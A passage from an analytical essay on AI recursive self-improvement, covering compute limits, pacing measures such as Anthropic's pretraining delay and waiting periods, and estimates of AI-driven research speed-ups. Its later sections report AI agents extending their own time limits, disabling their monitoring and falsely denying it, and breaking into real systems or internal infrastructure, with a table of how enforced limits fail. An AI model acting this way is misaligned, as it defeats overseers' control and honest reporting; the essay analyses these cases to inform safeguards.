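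Data could be another part that lags. Some researchers argue that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Filtering pretraining text seems to give a one-time gain, but Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help produce the tasks and environments used in later training. If so, the loop would improve its training data too.

Some parts also have a natural ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. The ceiling for AI software as a whole is much harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that a person's brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations while learning, and assume that the first AI to automate all AI research takes $10^{28}$ operations to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then be a 10,000-fold improvement. Human learning could itself be more efficient, since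 people spend few of their waking hours learning their profession and see little data for a brain of that size. Combining such factors, they place the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above that first system, and acknowledge that this involves a good deal of guesswork.

Even a distant ceiling on software improvement could end the acceleration early. In Davidson and Houlden's model, $r$ falls by an equal amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. If $r$ starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 a sixth of the way there, measured in doublings, and progress then begins to slow. With a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, software would have improved about 50-fold by that point. The steady decline is an assumption, and if $r$ stayed high until close to the ceiling, the acceleration would last much longer. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that the loop would compress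 more than three years of AI progress at the recent overall pace into one year, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

### Discoveries that need bigger training runs

The most serious doubt is whether algorithmic efficiency is separate from compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms for language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The improvements they tested added up to less than a tenfold gain. Including published estimates for those they could not test, the total was still below 100-fold.

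The missing gains appeared when they varied the amount of compute. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer. To reach a harder one, which took both designs more compute, it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's advantage therefore grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to about $10^{22}$ operations, their figure for a typical notable model's training run in 2023, and obtained the following breakdown:

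| Source of the gain, 2012 to 2023 | Gain in efficiency | Grows with compute? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other improvements combined | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, but a developer who had stayed at a small compute budget would have gained very little from them. At $10^{16}$ operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law over ten years.

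This makes the usual measurements of progress misleading for a loop with fixed compute. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models with the same modern design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their algorithms appear to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but don't improve at all when compared with ordinary transformers, even though nobody has discovered anything new in either case. Some of the efficiency growth in the calibrations above could be of this kind, and it would stop as soon as compute stopped growing.

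Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version. Usually, economists assume that capability is $A \times T$, where $T$ is training compute, so better algorithms always help. Suppose instead that an algorithm is useful only up to the scale of the run:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With $T$ fixed at 100, the two assumptions give:

| Quality of algorithms, $A$ | Capability if $C = A \times T$ | Capability if $C = \min(A,T) \times T$ |
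|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

In the last column, capability stops at $T^2$ however good the algorithms become, so a cap on training compute would also cap capability. The loop could still keep finding better algorithms, and if somebody then doubled the compute, capability would quadruple at once.

It is unclear how close the real world is to this extreme. The largest models in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold gain depends on extending a trend across several orders of magnitude. When the team raised or lowered the measured difference in trends by 25%, the two gains that grow with compute still made up most of the total on a logarithmic scale. But the team acknowledges that better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. Their account also ends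 in 2023, before much of the progress in reinforcement learning and in the tools around models.

History may also be a poor guide to what researchers would find under a cap. Because compute was growing, they had much more reason to look for methods that work well in large runs than for methods that make the most of small ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI told to improve itself on fixed compute might search in a different direction, as university groups with small budgets already do. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The nearest thing to a record of such a search is Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results, which show slow progress, though from a period when few of the best-funded researchers were looking for such methods.

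### Better at research, or better at everything?

The loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability. They call the skills that matter to the wider economy broad capability. AI's narrow capability could therefore accelerate even if its broad capability does not.

Whether broad capability keeps up depends on how much of each algorithmic gain still reaches it. Let $C_2$ be broad capability, and let $\varepsilon_{C_2,A}$ be its elasticity with respect to efficiency. Broad capability accelerates if

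$$\mathcal{E} + \frac{d\log \varepsilon_{C_2,A}}{d\log A} > 1$$

The second term is the percentage by which that elasticity changes when efficiency rises by 1%. If this term is −0.5 and the total elasticity of the narrow loop is 1.3, the sum is 0.8. Algorithmic progress would then accelerate while growth in broad capability slowed.

Acceleration could stay narrow if broader skills need data that the loop cannot generate. A program can check within minutes whether new training code is faster, but the results of a business decision or a medical treatment may take years to appear. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. They expect it to include mathematics, games and much of software development as well as AI research, because results in these fields are easy to verify.

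A narrow loop that optimizes only for benchmark scores could still produce methods that let models learn from far fewer examples or keep learning while in use. Either advance would ease the shortage of data that had held back broader skills, so the loop might broaden. Cunningham and colleagues think such spillovers are possible but do not estimate how likely they are.

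## Do limits on money, time and access stay where they were set?

Calculations about a loop on fixed compute assume that someone keeps the compute fixed. But the people who set a budget can raise it if the loop works well or lower it if the results worry them, and an agent may exceed a limit that nobody meant to change.

### Capability that pays for more compute

A more capable model earns more revenue or attracts more investment, the money buys chips, and the chips help produce the next model. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. Money raises capability directly when it pays for larger training runs or more data. It works through better algorithms when it pays for experiments or for running AI researchers. Both routes add to the core loop, in which better algorithms produce an AI that finds still better ones. Progress accelerates if

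$$q\,\varepsilon_{\dot A,C} + \varepsilon_{Y,C}\,\big[\,q\,(\varepsilon_{\dot A,E}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,K}) + \varepsilon_{C,T}+\varepsilon_{C,D}\,\big] > 1, \qquad q = \frac{\varepsilon_{C,A}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}}$$

The first term is the core loop. The economic terms after it represent how strongly capability raises a company's budget, multiplied by what the extra money achieves. $Y$ is the money a company can spend, $T$ is training compute, $D$ is data, $E$ is experiment compute, and $K$ is the inference compute that runs AI researchers. $C$ is again capability, $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, and $\dot A$ is the pace at which efficiency improves. Each $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of the first subscript with respect to the second.

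Cunningham and colleagues put no numbers on the economic terms, but their figures for the core loop allow a rough estimate of how large those terms must be. The core loop comes to about 0.57, so the economic terms must add another 0.43 to reach 1. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill guess for OpenAI, and data is left out, the economic terms add up to about 10.8 times $\varepsilon_{Y,C}$. The condition then holds if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises a company's budget by about 4%.

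This threshold is low. A budget growing 4% a point would not quite double over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, while AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. But some of that revenue probably came from customers adopting capabilities that older models already had. The formula also assumes that a company can buy more compute without driving up the price of chips, which is less plausible when every company is buying at once. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the wider economic loops to be slower than the algorithmic one.

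Cunningham and colleagues note that investors currently finance most of the laboratories' spending, based on the returns they expect. A budget can therefore rise well before a loop has earned anything, and it can fall even if the loop is working as well as before.

### Moving compute inside a company

A company can also raise a loop's budget by moving compute from other work instead of buying more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its internal coding agents' share of research compute had risen 100-fold in six months, which means it doubled about every 27 days. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it cannot grow 100-fold again.

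OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of agents at a similar pace. According to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the value of that use, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, has recently doubled about once a month. At that pace, an allowance that just covers this month's use will cover half of next month's. The heaviest users go through more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026). At the beginning of the year, the median researcher hardly used coding agents.

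### What holds spending down

Together, the companies cannot use more chips than manufacturers produce. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A single company can grow faster than this only by taking a larger share of the supply.

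The supply looks less tight for running agents. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (November 2026) counts all chips sold up to mid-2026 and attributes much of the growth to newer designs. Epoch AI expects that pace to slow too. If capacity for agents keeps growing faster than capacity in general, laboratories will find it easier to add AI agents as researchers than to provide the compute for their experiments.

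Money is another constraint. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). But quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss that it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Commitments on this scale depend on rapid growth, and they make a budget hard to cut because the company may owe the money even if it no longer wants the compute.

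Investors have become more nervous. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. A fall in share prices makes new chips harder to finance, but a laboratory can keep using the ones it has.

Data centers also need power and local consent. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, has 946 megawatts for its computers, nearly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition to data centers in the United States, had counted $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones by March 2025. These figures overstate the loss of capacity because a developer who fails in one county can try another, though moving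 takes time.

So far these obstacles have slowed the growth of compute but not stopped it. If a shortage of chips is what limits a loop, that limit still loosens 2.5-fold a year.

### Six weeks and 14 days

Owners can also choose to delay training. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic said it wanted time to improve the security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). It would postpone the run further if needed (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company also moved more than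 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to alignment projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

A second measure applies directly to the loop. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

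In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants instead to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up. In the first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he suggested that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The new steps cause only a small delay compared with a year or two. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Using its model of AI progress, the group estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

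A six-week delay can shrink to three days because only the training run waits. Researchers and their agents keep finding better methods during the delay, and the run can use those methods when it starts. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) calls this build-up of improvements an "algorithmic overhang" and gives it as a reason not to delay training itself.

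A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. Their results are in the last column of the table, and Lifland's are in the other two. All the estimates are for a wait that stays in force the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

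| Length of the wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60) |

The longest of these delays is less than three times the wait, and the delay to full automation of AI research is about as long as the wait, because research continues with the best model already in use. Gould and Bostock point out that this model is only slightly behind the one not yet in use. The estimates all come from the same model of AI progress, so they are not independent, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

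Amodei defends the six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate of two to three days, because Amodei is describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back against its rivals, while Lifland is describing how much later dangerous capabilities arrive.

Critics disagree about how much more to ask for. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei's approach to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) thinks 85 would have been fairer than 50. As an optimistic case, Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the takeoff of self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

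Lifland welcomes the waiting period but would make it longer, and would prefer caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. The underlying disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown in one country could not provide enough time, and Lifland wants an international agreement. Amodei's essays seem to suggest that the problem needs only another year, in which case domestic limits could provide much more of the time required.

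### Could anyone check?

Anthropic set these limits itself and can drop them. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that cheating after such a public statement would be risky, because an employee would probably expose it. Neither argument is conclusive, and outsiders cannot see the training schedule.

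Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, raised the same problem in September, after earlier temporary slowdowns. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

annawang describes a waiting period that an outsider could check. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days after that, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later, the developer could use this version only for safety testing. The filing date leaves no room for argument about when the wait began, and a different set of weights would produce a different hash, so the developer could not quietly substitute a newer version.

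The scheme still requires judgment. Somebody has to decide whether a model is "substantially more capable" than the last one to complete its wait, and the auditor could permit early use in an emergency. A hash identifies a set of weights but doesn't reveal where a company is running it, so the auditor would also need some view of the company's computers to verify the wait.

### If compute grew more slowly for years

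A lasting slowdown in compute would matter much more than a pause of weeks, at least on one set of assumptions. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. In the notation used above, with $H$ for the horizon, they assume

$$H = F(A\,T), \qquad \dot A \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

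The first equation makes the horizon depend on effective compute. In the second, efficiency improves faster with more experiment compute. The parameter $\lambda$ determines how much extra experiments help, and $\beta$ determines how much harder new ideas become to find. If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of experiment compute. Slower growth in compute therefore slows the growth of both factors in the first equation.

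Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that, if training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the two growth rates must be proportional:

$$g_H = c \times g_{\text{compute}}$$

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months, and the growth rate of compute halves after two years. Each month of the original schedule beyond the second year then takes two months. A milestone originally 18 months away still arrives on time, but one 42 months away arrives after 60 months, and one 70 months away arrives after 116.

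Whitfill and colleagues apply this to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that succeeds 80% of the time arrives seven years later than under the simple trend.

The dates are already outdated because they assume a doubling time of seven months, while Tadepalli's more recent figure is about 131 days. The proportional relationship is more useful. Whitfill and colleagues tested part of it on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, and for 95% after a correction for how well each model's size matched its amount of training data. But two families are a small sample, and the gains leveled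 off somewhat for the largest models.

The assumption about research is a more serious weakness. In the main model, only experiment compute improves algorithms, so adding AI researchers does nothing. The model therefore assumes that progress cannot accelerate on fixed hardware. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and also consider a version that includes labor, which gives the same result if labor and compute slow down together. But a laboratory short of chips might still get more work from AI researchers as they became more capable or needed less compute to run. The delays would then be shorter than forecast.

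### Instructions, timers and locks

An agent can exceed a limit even if the owner never changes it. Some limits are only stated in the agent's instructions, while others are enforced by something outside the agent, such as a billing account that stops paying, a scheduler that ends a job, or permissions that block a connection.

In 2024 Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a system that designed machine-learning experiments, ran them and wrote papers about the results. When some experiments ran past their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it changed the code so that the program kept restarting itself.

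The program enforced the time limit by stopping experiments that ran too long. But the limit was in code that the agent could edit, so it held only as long as the agent didn't change it. An agent might change it without wanting to escape control. If it is trying to complete an experiment and gets a timeout error, changing the limit is the quickest way to continue. Sakana AI recommended running such systems in a closed environment.

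The same distinction applies to other limits:

| Limit | Stated | Enforced | How the enforced version can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | "Spend no more than $100" | An account that stops paying at $100 | Charges arrive late, or the agent can use another account |
| Time | "Finish within an hour" | A scheduler on another machine ends the job | The agent can submit a new job |
| Access | "Stay inside the test network" | The machine has no outside connection | Somebody connects it by mistake |
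| Monitoring | "Leave the logs on" | Logs go to a system the agent cannot change | The agent's job includes managing that system |

The last column shows why companies do not enforce every limit. A research agent is useful because it can start jobs, change settings and repair the systems it works on, but the permissions it needs for this may also let it change its own limits. Removing those permissions strengthens the limits but makes the agent less useful.

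### Agents that weakened monitoring or left the test

In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that one then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pushes too hard to finish its task, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

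These cases happened partly because people gave the agents enough access to affect the monitoring, and partly because the agents read ordinary instructions far too broadly. Over-persistence could explain the broad reading, but it explains the false denial less well, because denying the change did not obviously help finish the task. The denial might still have been a mistake, since language models sometimes misreport their own actions. In either case, asking the agent was not a reliable way to find out whether the limit had held.

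Weakened monitoring is also harder to notice than overspending, which shows up on a bill. Weakening monitoring removes some of the evidence people would use to discover other violations.

Human error played a larger part in the incidents that Anthropic described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During four security tests, Claude models broke into real outside systems after being told that everything around them was a simulation. People had misconfigured the tests and left the models connected to the internet, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment to reach those systems.

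Anthropic nevertheless judged the models' behavior misaligned. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. The false instruction matters in judging them, since a person told that a target was fake might also explain away some signs that it was real. But an agent that trusts its instructions over the evidence will be dangerous whenever the instructions are wrong.

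Either a correct configuration or a more careful model would probably have prevented the harm, and a company has reason to want both because they fail in different circumstances. Checking the connection before a test protects against even a reckless model, unless someone makes a mistake. If someone does, training the model to stop when a simulation starts to look real still helps, as long as the model recognizes the signs.

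When access limits fail, owners may also tighten the other limits. In July 2026, according to The News International, OpenAI's coding agents broke into its internal research infrastructure. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and cut one class of GPU allocation by 59%, while its researchers' use of agents kept growing.

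## What else slows AI research at the leading laboratories?

Anthropic has described a future in which AI builds its own successors. In that future, compute alone sets the pace of research, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's summary in *即将IPO的大模型巨头，劝你暂停AI研究* (2026). But according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic thinks AI will more likely keep speeding up the work while people stay in control of it.

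People at the laboratories still choose projects, check results and decide what to train. If compute and initial design are the only limits, this human work must either matter little or be about to disappear.

### Anthropic: about twice as fast

The most detailed outside study of a laboratory's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on it, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

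Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

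*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that that interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either the index had understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

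The laboratories' unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that there was a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the pace before or after it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could describe progress this way.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now 1.9 times the old pace, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. New methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found earlier that models trained to reason at length improved two to three times as fast as other models, although one of its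 four measures showed no acceleration.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. This finding bears most directly on the word "only", but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

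There is some reason for caution about public figures, because Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two, while the private version added that a factor above two was plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

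### Google DeepMind: no clear change

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

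Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September. This sounds very different from Google's figure because it measures who wrote the code, while Google's measures whether a person took part. If an engineer tells an agent what to build and then corrects the result, the change can count toward both. AI now writes most of the code at both companies, but these figures don't show how much of the deciding and checking it does.

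*My picture of the present in AI*, which predates both reports, guessed that Google DeepMind had gained less from AI than its rivals because its models were worse at coding and research, and its staff probably used them less. If so, Google may simply have been behind. In late November, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains.

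The situation may have changed within weeks. Both statements could also be true of the same period, because AI could do much of the work without raising the pace if the work was also getting harder. An index the company tracks over time is better evidence about pace than a remark in an interview, but neither is independent.

### How much has AI taken over?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

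If Claude had done that 26% with no human effort and helped with nothing else, people would have had about 35% more time for the rest, which is too little to double the pace of progress. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from Claude's help with work that people still led. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it.

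The share is rising quickly. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year. But companies presumably hand over the easiest work first, so the second half could take longer to automate than the first.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

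Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate by how much, but some colleagues disagree with the analysis.

Kwa treats research as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. In the simplest version,

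$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the increase in code, $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and $U$ is the increase in a researcher's total output. If coding took half the time and AI helped with nothing else, eight times the code gives $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8 times the output.

This version assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Surprisingly, other values barely change the answer:

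| Elasticity | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If code cannot easily replace other work, researchers will spend less time coding as it gets faster. An eightfold increase in code then implies a very large speed-up per hour of coding, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up per hour is enough to explain the same increase. These differences almost cancel, so the overall speed-up in research is about the same in both cases.

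They cancel only because 8 is close to $e^2$, or about 7.4. Infobae, in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Putting 45 into Kwa's formulas gives 3.7 times the output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 12 times at an elasticity of 2. Code volume becomes a worse measure of research as AI writes more of the code.

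A line of code may also be worth less than before. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the estimate is rough. Correcting for this, and assuming that AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers also build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that shows how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa settles on about 2.5. Respondents to a METR (2026) survey similarly reported that AI tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

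A more productive researcher still needs compute. Kwa uses a rule suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{research speed-up} = (\text{labor speed-up})^{0.55} \times (\text{compute increase})^{0.45}$$

If researchers become 2.5 times as productive but get no extra compute, research goes about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to be 3.5 times as productive.

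### From ten times to twice

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, reasons in the other direction. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she asks how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress.

1. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. Since the growth of training compute has not sped up, algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
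2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute has not sped up either, the labor speed-up must be the square of that figure, or about four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires still more labor. Cotra's guess for the total is about ten.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. Cotra finds the match surprisingly good, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

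Kwa's 3.5 and Cotra's ten differ mainly because Kwa's rule leaves out the first and third steps. In both calculations, most of the lost speed comes from compute not growing any faster. This supports the view that compute is the main limit, but it follows from formulas that contain only labor, compute and the difficulty of finding ideas. Such formulas cannot show whether a slow approval process or a poor choice of projects is also holding research back.

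### Choosing what to study

AI models that do research could waste a lot of compute on questions that are not worth answering. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*), two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

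In a more encouraging comparison by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview chose a better next step than people 64% of the time. But Anthropic deliberately selected 129 moments from real research sessions when the person had gone down a wrong path, so the result does not show that Claude has better judgment overall. Another Claude model judged the choices.

The tests also measure different kinds of judgment. A good next step in a debugging session shows results within hours, while a good research proposal may take months. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on TasteVal, where every task had a quick and reliable score. Models seem to be acquiring judgment first where feedback is fast, as one would expect if they learn it from feedback.

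Anthropic suggests that research taste may be a skill that AI lacks only temporarily, as explaining jokes was. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that there was a better than 60% chance that an AI would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The TASTE results give no sign that newer models are closing the gap in judgment, though they do not refute Anthropic's suggestion. Even experts often disagree about proposals, so it is unclear what a model should learn from.

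Anthropic also argues that AI could accelerate research without acquiring good taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the researcher can get through 20 times as much work. Human judgment would then limit the pace, but research would still be much faster than it is today. This assumes that people choose as well when they make 20 times as many choices.

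### Checking the work

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. For example, an engineer who used to spend 5% of the week reviewing code would need 40% of the week to review eight times as much with the same care. Reviewing 45 times as much would take more than two weeks of work every week.

People must therefore already be reviewing faster, reading less or relying on AI to check AI. Anthropic has an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. It adds something to human checking, because in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs that the company's engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on its chatbot site.

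Unlike a shortage of chips, human review is a limit that a company can remove whenever it likes, by letting changes through unread. This would immediately speed up research, but it would also increase the risk. Agents at OpenAI have weakened the company's own monitoring, which is a good reason to keep people involved even when they slow the work. Review will remain a limit for as long as companies think it is worth the delay, and competition may lead them to abandon it sooner than is prudent.

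### Data, coordination and waiting

Some of the data a laboratory needs arrives only as fast as people produce it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, points out in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that people do not always find a model more productive when it is more accurate on paper. AI can write coding tasks and check the answers, so data need not hold back the skills those tasks teach. But finding out whether a model helps an office do better work over six months takes six months. Better predictions from early signs could shorten the wait, though someone would have to check them against real outcomes at least occasionally.

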